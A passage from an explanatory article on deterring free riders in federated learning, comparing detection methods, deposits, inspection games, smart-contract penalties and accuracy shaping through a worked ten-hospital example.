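A server also has to be able to leave an honest federation alone, but F1 isn't much use for judging this because there are no free riders to find. Nakamura also tested S2-WEF with every client honest, and it flagged 8.8 per cent of them on the census records and 9.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is almost one client per round in a federation of ten. When a free rider used the imitation table on CIFAR-10, less than 4 per cent of the flags were false. The likely reason is that the limit for the deviation score depends on the highest score in the group, which belongs to an honest client when there are no free riders.

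Unequal data also make honest clients look unusual. If a children's hospital joined a federation of general hospitals, its updates would stand out because its patients are different, but its data might be especially valuable because no other member has anything like them. Ukaye and colleagues similarly argue that scoring clients by their similarity to the average may penalise informative updates for being different. Chen and colleagues found that unequal data narrowed the gap between the scores of free riders and honest clients, and suspected that honest clients with poor data were part of the cause.

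Most methods that compare clients also need the majority to be honest. Recasens and colleagues, for example, usually flag a client if its score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Suppose a test gives every honest client 0 and every free rider 1. With three free riders among ten clients, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The free riders are about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the honest clients about 0.65, so the rule flags only the free riders. With seven free riders, these distances swap and the rule flags the three honest clients instead.

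*PASS* (2022), which proposes a way of auditing updates, notes that earlier defences assumed fewer than half of clients were free riders. S2-WEF makes the same assumption because it treats the median client as honest. Nakamura doubts that a model would improve with a free-riding majority, but in Fraboni and colleagues' experiments, the model reached about the same accuracy with 45 free riders out of 50 clients. The economic argument challenges the assumption even more, because if the server required an update from all ten hospitals at equilibrium, and the nine without data sent fakes, the one honest hospital would be the outlier.

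### Training and contributing

Even if these detectors worked perfectly, they would show only that a client trained. The hospital that labels 2,000 scans instead of 10,000 should pass them all, because it can train on the server's examples as instructed, its mix of labels comes from real patients, and its table records real changes to the weights.

Ukaye and colleagues come closer to measuring what a client adds. Their simulated free rider does train, but on a tiny dataset padded with duplicates. They score each client by how evenly its update spreads across the classes the model is learning, because more varied data should affect more classes. One version of the score also considers how well the client's update agrees with the combined update. The server then flags clients with outlying scores. In five experiments on CIFAR-10, each with one free rider among five clients, the method usually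 identified the free rider in the middle and later stages of training. It was less reliable early on, when it also flagged some honest clients.

A low score doesn't show that a client is withholding data. A rural clinic with 500 scans could get the same score as a hospital that trains on 500 and withholds another 9,500. Telling them apart requires knowing how much data each has, which the server can't determine from their updates.

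## What does identifying a free rider change?

Identifying free riders changes what clients choose to do only if getting caught leaves them worse off. Most papers on detection focus on identification. In some of the systems they describe, the server removes a fake update from the average, then sends the improved model to every client, including the one that sent the fake. Free riding can therefore remain a client's best choice even when detection is almost perfect.

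Karimireddy and colleagues observed in 2022 that most earlier work on free riding in federated learning catalogued or detected attacks instead of designing incentives to contribute data. In *FLET*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing defences deter little because they mostly evaluate clients after each round. Their system mixes test tasks with the real training tasks, hides from clients which is which, and adds a financial penalty.

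Nakamura argues for detection. He accepts that organisations in cross-silo projects often know each other and have signed contracts, but points out that a contract doesn't prove that anyone did the training it requires. A hospital that has agreed to a large penalty for not training risks nothing if nobody can tell whether it trained. So a penalty without detection fails too, and a federation can work out how much of each it needs with simple arithmetic.

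### When getting caught outweighs the gain

Take the ten hospitals again, and suppose that nine of them each supply 100 records. The tenth nets 0.787 if it does the same and 0.883 if it supplies nothing and gets away with it. Let q be the probability that the server catches it and acts on the discovery at some point in the collaboration, and let x be what the hospital nets in that case. Free riding then has an expected net benefit of

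(1 − q) × 0.883 + q × x.

This is no better than contributing if

q × (0.883 − x) ≥ 0.883 − 0.787.

The right-hand side is the gain from free riding, 0.097 before rounding. The bracket on the left is the hospital's loss from getting caught, compared with what it would have had if it had free ridden and not been caught. In general, free riding has no expected benefit when the probability of getting caught times the loss is at least as large as the gain.

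This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If an offence brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U is how much the offender values a given amount. For a hospital that cares only about its average net benefit, this reduces to the condition above. Becker also remarks that societies don't generally consider conviction sufficient punishment, which is why courts also impose fines or prison terms. Flagging a client is equivalent to convicting it, so the server still has to choose a penalty.

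If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters. A 10 per cent chance of losing 1 deters them as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing 0.2. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment than to a proportional rise in the chance of conviction, and those who enjoy risk do the opposite. Judges often say that certainty matters more than severity, which, Becker points out, would imply that offenders enjoy risk. A hospital probably doesn't enjoy risk, so a penalty somewhat smaller than the formula gives might deter it.

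Becker finds that when offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous punishment, because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs little. This policy is hard to apply to federated learning. If the server catches only one free rider in ten and lets it keep the model, the fine has to be 0.97 to deter free riding. That is more than the 0.787 a hospital nets from honest membership, and a hospital might refuse to join if a mistake could cost it that much. The server might also have trouble collecting the fine without a deposit.

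Becker didn't assume that society should prevent every offence, because prevention uses resources too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, WEF-defense lengthened training by about 24 per cent on average. In the ten-hospital example, a single free rider gains 0.097 while the other nine lose about 0.03 in total, because 1,000 records were already more than the hospitals' combined interests justified. The stronger reason for deterrence is that all ten hospitals have the same incentive to free ride, and if they all act on it, the total falls to 100 records.

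### What the server does after a flag

S2-WEF, the most accurate of the recent detectors, imposes no penalty on the clients it flags. In Nakamura's algorithm, the server leaves flagged clients out of that round's average and broadcasts the result. He confirms that every client downloads the same model, whatever the server detected in the previous round. He says this helps detection, probably because the server uses the models it has broadcast to work out what a fake update would look like. He acknowledges that giving every client the same model may be unfair, and leaves the design of matching incentives to future work.

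In the formula, x is then 0.883, the same as if the server had detected nothing. The loss is zero, so even q = 1 does not deter free riders.

Getting caught may even benefit the free rider, because the server removes its fake updates, which slow training. In one test on CIFAR-10, one client in ten used Nakamura's imitation of a real table. The shared model, which the free rider also received, was 89.7 per cent accurate, compared with 90.3 per cent when every client trained and the server checked nobody. In a similar set of tests, S2-WEF detected this imitation every time.

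The other detectors differ in what follows a flag:

| Detector | What the server does with a free rider | What the free rider loses |
|---|---|---|
| STD-DAGMM (Lin and colleagues) | Is meant to withhold the final model and any payment | The final model, but not the versions it received during training |
| WEF-defense (Chen and colleagues) | Builds it a separate model from the flagged clients' updates | The shared model, from that round on |
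| FRIDA (Recasens and colleagues) | In one experiment, leaves its update out of the average | Nothing, unless the server also stops sending it the model |
| Entropy scores (Ukaye and colleagues) | Gives its update less weight in the average and sends it the new model | Influence over the model |
| S2-WEF (Nakamura) | Leaves its update out of that round's average and sends it the new model | Nothing |

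Lin and colleagues assume that clients take part to earn money or the right to use the finished model, and they want to use detection to deny free riders both. Their experiments, however, cover only detection. When Recasens and colleagues removed the flagged updates in their experiment, training progressed almost as if there had been no free riders. The researchers leave open when the server should remove a detected client.

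Procaccia and colleagues found that a client's own records can help it more than other clients' records do, so losing influence over the model can matter to a client that has real data. If the server gave a children's hospital little weight, the hospital would probably get a model less suited to children. A client that made up its update has no data in the average, so it loses nothing when the server gives it less weight.

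WEF-defense imposes a serious loss, because a free rider that the server separates from the honest clients gets a nearly useless model on most of the datasets. The loss depends on the server identifying the right clients. Chen and colleagues compared WEF-defense with CFFL, an older method in which the server scores clients on its own validation data and gives better models to those with higher scores. In a test on census records where one free rider reused past model changes, CFFL gave it a model that was 79 per cent accurate, the same as with no defence. Fakes of this kind barely affect accuracy, so a score based on accuracy may not fall by much.

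None of these experiments could have measured deterrence, because the free riders in them don't respond to what the server does. In Nakamura's main tests, for example, the free rider keeps faking its updates however often the server flags it. The accuracy figures from Chen and colleagues show whether a client that is determined to free ride ends up with a good model, but not whether a client with data would decide to contribute.

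### Expelling free riders

Suppose the server expels any hospital it catches faking, before that hospital has received a useful model. The hospital then has to collect 100 records and train alone, for a net benefit of 0.65. Getting caught lowers its net benefit by 0.233, so q must be at least 0.097/0.233, or about 0.41, to deter faking. The best detectors caught far more than 41 per cent of the fakes in their published tests. Combined with expulsion, they could plausibly make faking worse than contributing for a hospital that can do either.

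Expelling honest hospitals by mistake raises the required probability, q, because it makes contributing less rewarding. If the server expels 10 per cent of honest hospitals, contributing has an expected net benefit of 0.9 × 0.787 + 0.1 × 0.65, or 0.773, and q must reach 0.47.

That calculation counts mistakes over the whole collaboration, but detectors make a decision in every round. When all clients were honest, S2-WEF flagged 8.8 per cent of them per round on the census records. If the server expelled clients after one flag, and the false flags fell at random, only about 1 per cent of honest clients would remain after the 50 rounds of training. Contributing would then be worth hardly more than free riding. The server could wait for several flags before expelling a client, but free riders would also stay longer.

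A client that has no data, and no way of getting any, is harder to deter because its only alternative to free riding is to have no model. If the server catches it nine times out of ten and expels it, it still expects to net about 0.088 from trying, assuming that faking uses no resources. Expulsion alone would deter it only if detection were certain. Becker notes that prison reduces crime partly because people can't commit offences while they are inside. Expulsion similarly keeps the model from most clients without data that try to free ride. To deter them at that rate of detection, the server would also need a fine of about 0.098.

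Much of the detection literature is about free riders that lack resources. Recasens and colleagues, for instance, concentrate on these clients rather than on those that withhold resources. Clients without resources still choose whether to join, so a penalty can affect their decision too.

### Keeping the models already received

An expelled client usually keeps a copy of the model, because in every round the server sends it the current version before it returns anything for the server to inspect. Lin and colleagues tested their detector at round 5 and again at round 80, when the model was almost finished. A free rider first caught in round 80 would not receive the final version but could keep one nearly as good.

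Suppose a hospital leaves the federation with a copy of the model that has an accuracy of 0.75. It can use the copy without collecting any records, so it nets 0.75 instead of the 0.65 it would get by training alone. Its loss from getting caught shrinks to 0.133, so q must be at least 0.72 to deter free riding. If the copy's accuracy is above 0.787, the hospital does better by free riding even if the server is certain to expel it.

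Tests of WEF-defense on German road signs suggest that identifying a free rider can matter within a few rounds. In the first round, Chen and colleagues caught the free riders that added noise to the received model, which obtained at best a model that was about 5 per cent accurate. Those that reused past changes lasted until the third round and obtained one that was 35 per cent accurate, probably in part because they had access for longer. Neither model would be much use to a driver, whereas both kinds of free rider obtained a model that was about 95 per cent accurate when the server had no defence.

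A client might contribute honestly until the model is nearly finished and then stop, since it would lose little by being expelled at that point. Stopping late also saves it less, because it has already acquired its data and avoids only the work of the remaining rounds. Expulsion is a greater threat if the model needs regular updating. If the hospitals retrain every year on data from new patients and scanners, an expelled hospital's copy gradually goes out of date.

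### Coming back under another name

Expulsion also assumes that the client stays out and doesn't rejoin under another identity. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) cites game-theoretic studies of how to deter free riding, including some that allow for clients that collude or for Sybils, which are multiple identities controlled by one party.

Suppose an expelled hospital can rejoin under a new name at a cost of r, and the server has the same chance q of catching it each time. If the hospital keeps trying, it will be caught q/(1 − q) times on average before it succeeds, so its expected net benefit is 0.883 − r × q/(1 − q). With q at 0.9, it expects to be caught nine times, so free riding is worthwhile if a new name costs less than about 0.011, the cost of collecting eleven records. With q at 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.097. Even if the server catches the hospital every time,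 each new name may give it a few more rounds of access to the model.

Expulsion is a more credible threat in cross-silo projects, for which most detectors have been designed, than in projects that run on people's phones. A server that coordinates millions of phones may not recognise one it has already expelled. A project among ten hospitals can check who its members are, and a hospital can't easily pretend to be another one. An expelled hospital might still rejoin through a subsidiary or get a copy of the model from a member.

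### Training a little instead of faking

Suppose the server catches every faked update, expels the sender before it has received a useful model, and never readmits it. A hospital no longer gains by faking, but it can collect one record, train on it in every round, and send in a real update. The model then learns from 901 records, and the hospital nets 0.882, which is 0.096 more than it would net by supplying 100 records. Undetected faking would have gained it 0.097, so perfect detection reduces the hospital's gain by 0.001, the cost of collecting one record.

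If all ten hospitals react this way, the equilibrium hardly changes either. Without a detector, the hospital with the lowest costs supplies all 100 records. With a perfect detector, it supplies 91 and the other nine supply one each. All ten pass the test, and the model's accuracy is still 0.75.

Becker's model allows for offenders who switch from one offence to another. In it, the number of offences a person commits depends partly on the chances of conviction and the punishments for other offences, and he cites evidence that offenders do switch. The free rider that passed one of Recasens and colleagues' tests by training only on the server's examples did something similar.

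Some detectors might notice an update based on a single scan. A hospital could make its update look more ordinary by training on 20 scans, and it would still gain 0.077. Ukaye and colleagues' scores are designed to detect such differences, but under their method a client with a low score still receives the model.

Nakamura suggests that a detector could deter free riders without punishing them. If the server varied the layer it examined, a free rider would have to learn to produce convincing tables for many layers. For a large model, this might take so much computing that honest participation would be the more rational choice. The argument doesn't account for the option of training on very little data. Training on 20 records takes less computing than training on 100, and still produces a real table.

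Bornstein and colleagues instead base the penalty on how much data a client uses. When a client joins, it agrees to pay if it trains on less data than it would have used alone, and they prove that its best choice is then to use that amount. Each hospital would have used 100 records alone, so a hospital that trained on one record would have to pay even though its update was real. However, the server has to know how many records the hospital used to charge the penalty, and a detector of faked updates doesn't measure that.

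## How much detection does a penalty need?

Even a weak detector can deter free riding if each client must leave a deposit that it loses if it fails a check. In one scheme, repeating two calculations out of a hundred is enough to make faking any of them unprofitable. But this works only if honest clients hardly ever fail the check and the server keeps checking after everyone has stopped free riding.

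### Repeating two calculations in a hundred

Training a neural network takes many stages, and in each one the computer does the same kind of calculation over and over with different numbers. Zhang and Muhr (2021), in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, propose repeating a few of these calculations to see whether the client really did them. A small program, the monitor, does this on the client's own machine, so the data stay there. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The scheme has four steps:

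1. Before joining, the client pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes agreed payments automatically.
2. In each stage, the client does all n calculations and sends the monitor a short code derived from the results. It can't change a result later, because the code would no longer match.
3. The monitor picks p of the calculations at random, repeats them and compares the answers.
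4. If an answer is wrong, the client loses its deposit and has to leave. Otherwise it goes on to the next stage. The server accepts only updates that the monitor has signed.

Let c be the cost of doing all n calculations in a stage, and d the deposit. Zhang and Muhr prove that a client that wants to maximise its profit should do every calculation honestly if p is at least 2 and

d ≥ c / (1 − e^−(p−1)).

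With p = 2, the deposit has to be about 1.58c. Suppose a stage has 100 calculations. Faking one of them saves the client 0.01c, but the monitor has a 2 per cent chance of picking it, so the client's expected loss is 0.03c. Faking all 100 saves c, but the monitor is certain to notice, and the client loses 1.58c.

The proof deals with small and large amounts of cheating separately. If a client fakes m calculations, where m is at most (1 − 1/p)n, its chance of getting caught is greater than m/n, so it expects to lose more than the mc/n it saves. If it fakes more than (1 − 1/p)n, its chance of getting caught is above 1 − e^−(p−1), and the deposit is large enough to outweigh even a saving of c.

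The formula is conservative because it understates the chance of getting caught. For a client that fakes 50 calculations out of 100, it puts the chance at 64 per cent, but checking two different calculations picked at random would expose the client 75 per cent of the time. One check per stage would be enough if the deposit were slightly larger than c, because a client that faked m calculations would save mc/n and lose its deposit with probability m/n. The proof also leaves out the value of staying in the federation, which a cheat would lose along with its deposit.

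The deposit needs to cover only one stage, because the monitor checks each stage before the next begins. In Zhang and Muhr's tests, the slowest stage of a large convolutional layer, which scans an image for patterns, took about a ninth of a second without checks. At $1 per hour of computing, a deposit of less than a hundredth of a cent would cover that stage.

The checks were also quick, taking 360 microseconds for that layer in the forward step, which produces the model's answer. Running the whole step in the protected environment, which would also guarantee honest work, took 76,868 microseconds. The client needed much longer to prepare for the checks, because it had to compute the codes. Its time rose from 74,196 to 84,815 microseconds in the forward step, and from 112,449 to 173,460 in the backward step, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Over both steps, honest clients therefore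 spent about 38 per cent more time on the layer. The backward step for one large layer of another type took six times as long as usual. Zhang and Muhr timed single layers on one desktop computer, so the overhead for a whole model would depend on its mix of layers.

### Why the deposit can be so small

The deposit is tiny because it only has to outweigh the cost of computing. A hospital saves far more by not labelling scans, and it keeps its deposit as long as it trains properly on the few it has labelled. The monitor does count the records that each client registers, though, and a larger penalty, such as Bornstein and colleagues' fine for using too little data, would need that information.

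The monitor also has to know that the records are real, or a client could invent some scans and train on them faithfully. Zhang and Muhr assume that an authorised person has digitally signed each record. This seems feasible for medical data, but the radiologist who signs a hospital's scans probably works for the hospital. Zhang and Muhr also assume that the server doesn't collude with any client.

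Cryptographic proofs can verify training without trusted hardware. Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026) propose Falafel, in which clients prove that they trained correctly without revealing anything else about their data or intermediate models.

Most importantly, Zhang and Muhr assume that an honest client never fails a check. This is reasonable when the monitor repeats the same calculation, although a graphics card and an ordinary processor may round numbers differently, which could make an exact comparison fail. Detectors that look for unusual updates sometimes fail honest clients, so a deposit that would deter free riders could also keep honest clients away.

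In the ten-hospital example, one hospital gains 0.097 by supplying nothing while the others supply 100 records each. Let q be the probability that a free rider loses its deposit over the whole collaboration, and f the probability that an honest hospital does. Honest hospitals also risk their deposits, so deterrence depends on the difference q − f. If hospitals keep the model even when they lose their deposits, the deposit must be at least 0.097/(q − f) to deter free riding. A hospital nets 0.65 by training alone, so it won't join a collaboration that nets it less.

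| Free riders that lose the deposit | Honest hospitals that lose it | Smallest deposit that deters | Honest hospital's expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.787 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.07 | 0.776 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.93 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 8% | 4.83 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.775 |

A detector that catches 10 per cent of free riders can therefore be as good for honest hospitals as one that catches 90 per cent, if it wrongly flags far fewer of them. But the weaker detector needs a deposit about nine times as large. In this example, a deposit can deter free riders without driving honest hospitals away as long as f is less than about 59 per cent of q. That assumes the hospitals don't mind risk and can all afford the deposit.

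### Hiding tests among real tasks

A client that knows which work the server will check can do that work honestly and fake the rest. Zhang and Muhr's monitor prevents this by choosing what to check after the client has committed to its results. FLET, Guo and colleagues' system of hidden tests and fines, relies instead on clients not knowing which tasks are tests. The server makes the tests from reference datasets, for which it presumably knows what honest training should produce.

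Whether this deters a client depends on how likely it thinks a task is to be a test. Suppose faking a task saves it 1 and the fine is 6. If one task in ten is a test and the client can't tell which, the average fine per faked task is 0.6, less than the client saves, so it fakes them all. The server could run more tests, raise the fine, or change what the client knows. Guo and colleagues do the last of these by having the server reveal task requirements in a way that misleads free riders.

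Suppose, for example, that the server gives a short deadline to all the tests and to half the real tasks. When the client sees a short deadline, the probability that the task is a test is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 per cent. The expected fine for faking it is now 1.09, so the client does the work. The client can still safely fake the tasks with long deadlines, so it now fakes 45 per cent of the tasks instead of all of them.

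Guo and colleagues analyse FLET as a game in which only the server knows which tasks are tests. They look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs match how the other side behaves. The players make definite choices in some of these equilibria and randomise in others. The paper gives an algorithm that guides the players towards equilibrium. In its experiments, FLET suppressed free riding and left the server and the clients better off.

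The tests may stop working if clients learn to recognise them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, which also considers hidden and randomised tests, points out that the detail and timing of feedback affect clients' incentive to game the tests. A server that publishes every result after each round helps clients work out which tasks were tests. It could instead wait several rounds, or show each client only its own results. Because FLET's tests use reference data, they probably reveal more about whether a client trains than about how much of its own data it contributes.

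### Why a server might stop checking

So far, we have assumed that clients can rely on the server to check their work. But checks cost money, so a server that expects every client to train has no reason to run them. If it stops checking, clients no longer have a reason to train. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have used it to study tax audits, arms control and fare dodging.

Suppose faking an update saves a client $100 and the fine is $500. A check costs the server $20 and always exposes a fake, while a fake that it misses does $200 of damage. If the server always checked, the client would always train, and the server would do better to stop checking. If it never checked, the client would always fake, and the server would do better to start. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random. Neither would do that unless its two options were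 equally good, which determines the probabilities:

- **Checking.** Training and faking are equally good for the client if the probability of a check times $500 equals $100. The server therefore checks 20 per cent of updates.
- **Faking.** Checking and not checking are equally good for the server if the probability of a fake times $200 equals $20. The client therefore fakes 10 per cent of its updates.

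If the fine doubles to $1,000, the server checks only 10 per cent of updates, because that is enough to make the client indifferent between faking and training honestly. The client still fakes 10 per cent of updates, because the server's costs haven't changed. The share of updates that are undetected fakes therefore rises from 8 to 9 per cent.

Tsebelis (1990) reached this conclusion about crime by modelling it as a game between criminals and the police. He found that under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties don't affect crime at equilibrium. Becker's calculation gives a different answer because it treats the chance of conviction as fixed, whereas in Tsebelis's game the police respond to what criminals do. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the crime rate doesn't depend on the gain from crime either, and uses evolutionary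 game theory to argue that the paradox can be resolved in finite populations.

The result also changes if the server keeps the fine. With a $500 fine, the server is then $700 better off catching a fake than missing it, so the client fakes only about 3 per cent of its updates. A larger fine would reduce that share further. But a server that profits from fines also has a reason to accuse honest clients.

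### Announcing the checks in advance

The server can avoid the problem by announcing how often it will check and then checking that often, regardless of what it expects to find. If it checks 21 per cent of updates, a client expects to pay $105 in fines for faking an update and save only $100, so it trains instead. The checks cost the server $4.20 per update, compared with $20 for checks and damage together in the mixed equilibrium. A larger fine now lowers the server's costs. If the fine is $1,000, checking 11 per cent of updates is enough and costs $2.20 per update.

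*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities before the other player acts. The other player can't openly threaten to break its word, because it has promised to perform a duty. A hospital that has signed an agreement to train is in a similar position. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) studied games in which one player commits to a set of probabilities and the other responds. The player who commits can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both choose at once.

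Committing isn't always better, though. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers offenders who act first by taking an irreversible step that the enforcer can see. If a hospital dismissed its labelling staff before training began, the server might do better to check that hospital closely than to stick to an announced rate.

The server also has to make its announcement believable. Once every client trains, the server could save $4.20 per update by secretly stopping the checks. Zhang and Muhr's proof doesn't address this, since it shows only how a client should respond to a given number of checks. They do assume that the server pays a penalty if it misses cheating, but if nobody detects a fake, it's unclear who would know to impose the penalty. And when every client is honest, there is no cheating to miss, so the penalty gives the server no reason to keep checking.

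Their monitor may offer a better answer, because trusted hardware can usually prove which program it is running. Clients could therefore confirm that the monitor will carry out two checks in every stage, whatever the server prefers. The checks also use so few resources that the server would gain little by dropping them.

### Letting a program take the deposit

A smart contract can also make the penalty more believable, because the client has already paid and the server can't decide to be lenient. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) uses one against clients that plant backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misclassify examples carrying a particular mark. The system can use any detector, so a federation could also try it against free riders.

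Each client pays a deposit and, in every round, posts to a public blockchain a code derived from its update. The code shows whether someone has since altered the stored update. Any client can accuse another. If the smart contract confirms the accusation, the accused loses its deposit, which the other clients share. Otherwise, the accuser loses its own deposit.

This discourages careless accusations, and possibly some well-founded ones too. With ten clients and equal deposits, an accuser gains a ninth of a deposit if it is right and loses a full deposit if it is wrong. On money alone, accusing is worthwhile only if the client is at least 90 per cent sure. Even then, it would do better to let another client make the accusation, since it would get the same share without the risk, so clients have a reason to free-ride on enforcement as well.

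The contract's decision also depends on the detector's accuracy. Desai and colleagues' detector, which needs to know what the backdoor looks like, ranks clients by how much they contributed to it. It ranked the attackers highest in three of four tests. In the fourth, which had 100 clients with unequal data and 10 attackers, six of the ten highest-ranked clients were honest. If a contract had taken the deposits of those ten, it would have punished 40 per cent of the attackers and only about 7 per cent of the honest clients, but most of those punished would have been honest. By the earlier calculation, a free-rider detector with those error rates could still deter the ten hospitals with a deposit of 0.29.

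BlockFLA pays clients more if they send their updates faster, and a client that skips training can send one almost immediately. A federation would need to change this payment rule before using BlockFLA against free riders.

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) covers only payments. The server decides by any method what each client has earned, and in every round it posts a code for the table of rewards on the blockchain. In one version of the system, anyone who finds an inconsistency can challenge the table before a deadline. A server that can't justify its table loses money, and so does a client whose challenge fails. Neither penalty applies to free riders, and the smart contract will pay a free rider if the server's method gives it full credit.

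Handling the rewards for 800 clients over 50 rounds on a public test network would have cost about $4 at February 2026 prices. A second version, in which the server proves every table correct and nobody has to wait for disputes, would have cost $5.54. In the cheaper version, each challenge or reply restarts the waiting period, so a client willing to keep losing money could delay everyone's payment.

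The cheaper version also depends on clients to check the server, which is another inspection game. Liang and colleagues argue that clients will check if the reward for exposing a dishonest server exceeds the fee for a challenge. But in their proof, clients receive that reward even when the server is honest and there is nothing to expose. A client that trusts the server does at least as well by not checking, even though checking takes little effort.

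### Clients that can't afford a deposit

Deposits exclude clients that can't raise the money, including some that would have contributed honestly. If the server catches 10% of free riders, each of the ten hospitals needs a deposit of 0.97, almost ten times what it costs to collect 100 records. That might be a minor expense for a large hospital, but it might keep a rural clinic out. BlockFLA also requires every client to keep a wallet with enough cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees.

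The server could instead offer a reward and pay it only to clients that pass. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because proving in every round that each client trained would take too many resources. In its model, the server sets the reward and each client's chance of being checked so that every client is willing to join and train, at the lowest total cost to the server.

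Suppose training costs a client $100 and a check costs the server $400. A client that fakes its training keeps the reward unless the server checks it, so to deter faking, the reward times the chance of a check has to be at least $100. If the server checked every client, it could pay a reward of $100, for a total of $500 per client. The server spends least by paying $200 and checking half the clients, for a total of $400 per client. Honest clients then get $100 more than their costs, and none has to pay anything in advance. In a cross-silo project with no outside buyer, however, the members would have to supply that money themselves.

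## Can the quality of the model serve as the reward?

A server can reward clients without paying them by giving better models to those that contribute more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that one such rule, accuracy shaping, stops rational clients from free riding and gets as much data from them as any rule without payments could. But the clients gain nothing from it, because the rule turns the whole benefit of collaborating into extra data. The rule also requires the server to know what data cost, count each client's data correctly, and keep the full model away from clients that haven't earned it.

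### How accuracy shaping works

The server announces in advance how accurate a model each client will get for each amount of data. Up to m*, the amount it would collect alone, a client gets a model only as accurate as its own data would produce. Beyond m*, each extra record earns slightly more accuracy than it costs, so a client that supplies m records gets an accuracy of

a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*),

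where c is the cost of a record and ε is a tiny bonus. This continues until the client has earned the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data. After that it simply receives the full model.

In the ten-hospital example, a hospital working alone would collect 100 records, and collecting each record has a cost equivalent to 0.001 in accuracy. The table shows one hospital's options, leaving out the bonus, when the other nine supply a total of 2,347 records.

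| Records the hospital supplies | Accuracy it receives | Records needed to train a model that accurate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.667 | 50 | 0.617 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 178 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 400 | 0.65 |
| 250 | 0.90 | 1,600 | 0.65 |
| 261 | 0.911 | 2,608 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.911 | 2,647 | 0.611 |

One way to control the accuracy is to limit how much of the other hospitals' data goes into a client's model. A hospital that supplies 200 records, for instance, would get a model trained on those and 200 from elsewhere. Karimireddy and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the full model.

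Other researchers had already proposed rewarding clients with better models, mainly to be fair to them. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) requires that clients with equally useful data get equally valuable models, and that a client whose data improve gets a better one. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the guarantees of such schemes assume clients are already willing to contribute the data they have. Accuracy shaping instead starts from how much data each client would choose to collect.

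### Why each hospital supplies 261 records

Under standard practice, a hospital collects less when the others collect more. Accuracy shaping reverses this, because more data from the others improves the full model and so raises the highest accuracy a hospital can earn. If the other nine supply 100 records each, the tenth does best to supply 241. If they all supply 241, its best choice rises to 259. They settle at about 261 each, or 2,608 in total, giving the model an accuracy of 0.911. Under standard practice, they would have had 100 records in total and an accuracy of 0.75.

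This is the only equilibrium. A hospital that supplies less can gain by adding a record, since the reward for that record outweighs the loss from supplying it. A hospital that supplies more gives up 0.001 for a record that improves the full model by less than 0.00001.

Without payments, no other rule could get more data. Each hospital can net 0.65 by training alone, so to keep it in the federation, its model must be worth at least 0.65 plus the cost of its records. If each hospital supplied 300 records, each would need a model with an accuracy of 0.95 to stay, but their combined 3,000 records produce an accuracy of only 0.913.

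At equilibrium, every hospital has earned the full model, so the server never has to hand out a worse one. The hospitals supply 261 records because they would receive a worse model if they supplied fewer. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a credible threat, but its credibility rests on their assumption that the server always follows its announced rule. They also note that, privacy aside, society benefits most from free access to data once the data exist. A server that cares about patients might therefore give the full model to a hospital that supplied too few records, and hospitals that expect this have less reason to contribute.

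Unlike under standard practice, the total also grows with the number of clients. With 1,000 hospitals, each would supply about 296 records.

### Who benefits

Each hospital spends 0.261 on records and gets a model with an accuracy of 0.911, so it nets 0.65, the same as it would alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this is true for every client as the bonus shrinks to zero. All the gain from collaborating goes into data, which benefits the people who use or depend on the model.

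The hospitals would prefer the free riding. Under standard practice, one of them nets 0.65 and the other nine net 0.75 each, so accuracy shaping reduces their combined net benefit by 0.9. But patients get a much better model. If we count patients' interests separately from the hospitals', the change is worthwhile overall as long as a given improvement in accuracy is worth at least 56 per cent as much to a hospital's patients as to the hospital.

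Accuracy shaping looks worse when compared with the best arrangement for the hospitals, in which they share the cost of 464 records and net 0.811 each. To justify increasing the total from 464 to 2,608 records, accuracy would have to be worth three times as much to the patients as to the hospitals. The last record costs about 13 times what it is worth to all ten hospitals together.

The server could also use the threat of a worse model to collect less data than this. Suppose it gives the full model to any hospital that supplies at least 47 records, and gives each of the others only the model that its own data would produce. A hospital that supplied fewer than 47 would net about 0.61 at most, so they all supply 47 and net 0.811. The excess data come from the server's aim of collecting as much as possible, not from using the model as a reward.

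Alkarmi and colleagues show that payments based on the Shapley value can also lead clients to contribute too much data. The Shapley value averages what a client would add to every possible smaller group of clients. A record is worth more in a small group, so the payments encourage clients to keep contributing even when the extra data cost more than they are worth.

Under accuracy shaping, a client benefits from cutting its costs, even though a client with lower costs has to supply more records before it gets anything from the others, and then earns less accuracy per record. If one of the ten hospitals halved its cost per record, it would supply about 400 records instead of 261 and net 0.712 instead of 0.65. It would gain the same amount by halving its cost while training alone.

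### Tasks that no hospital could afford alone

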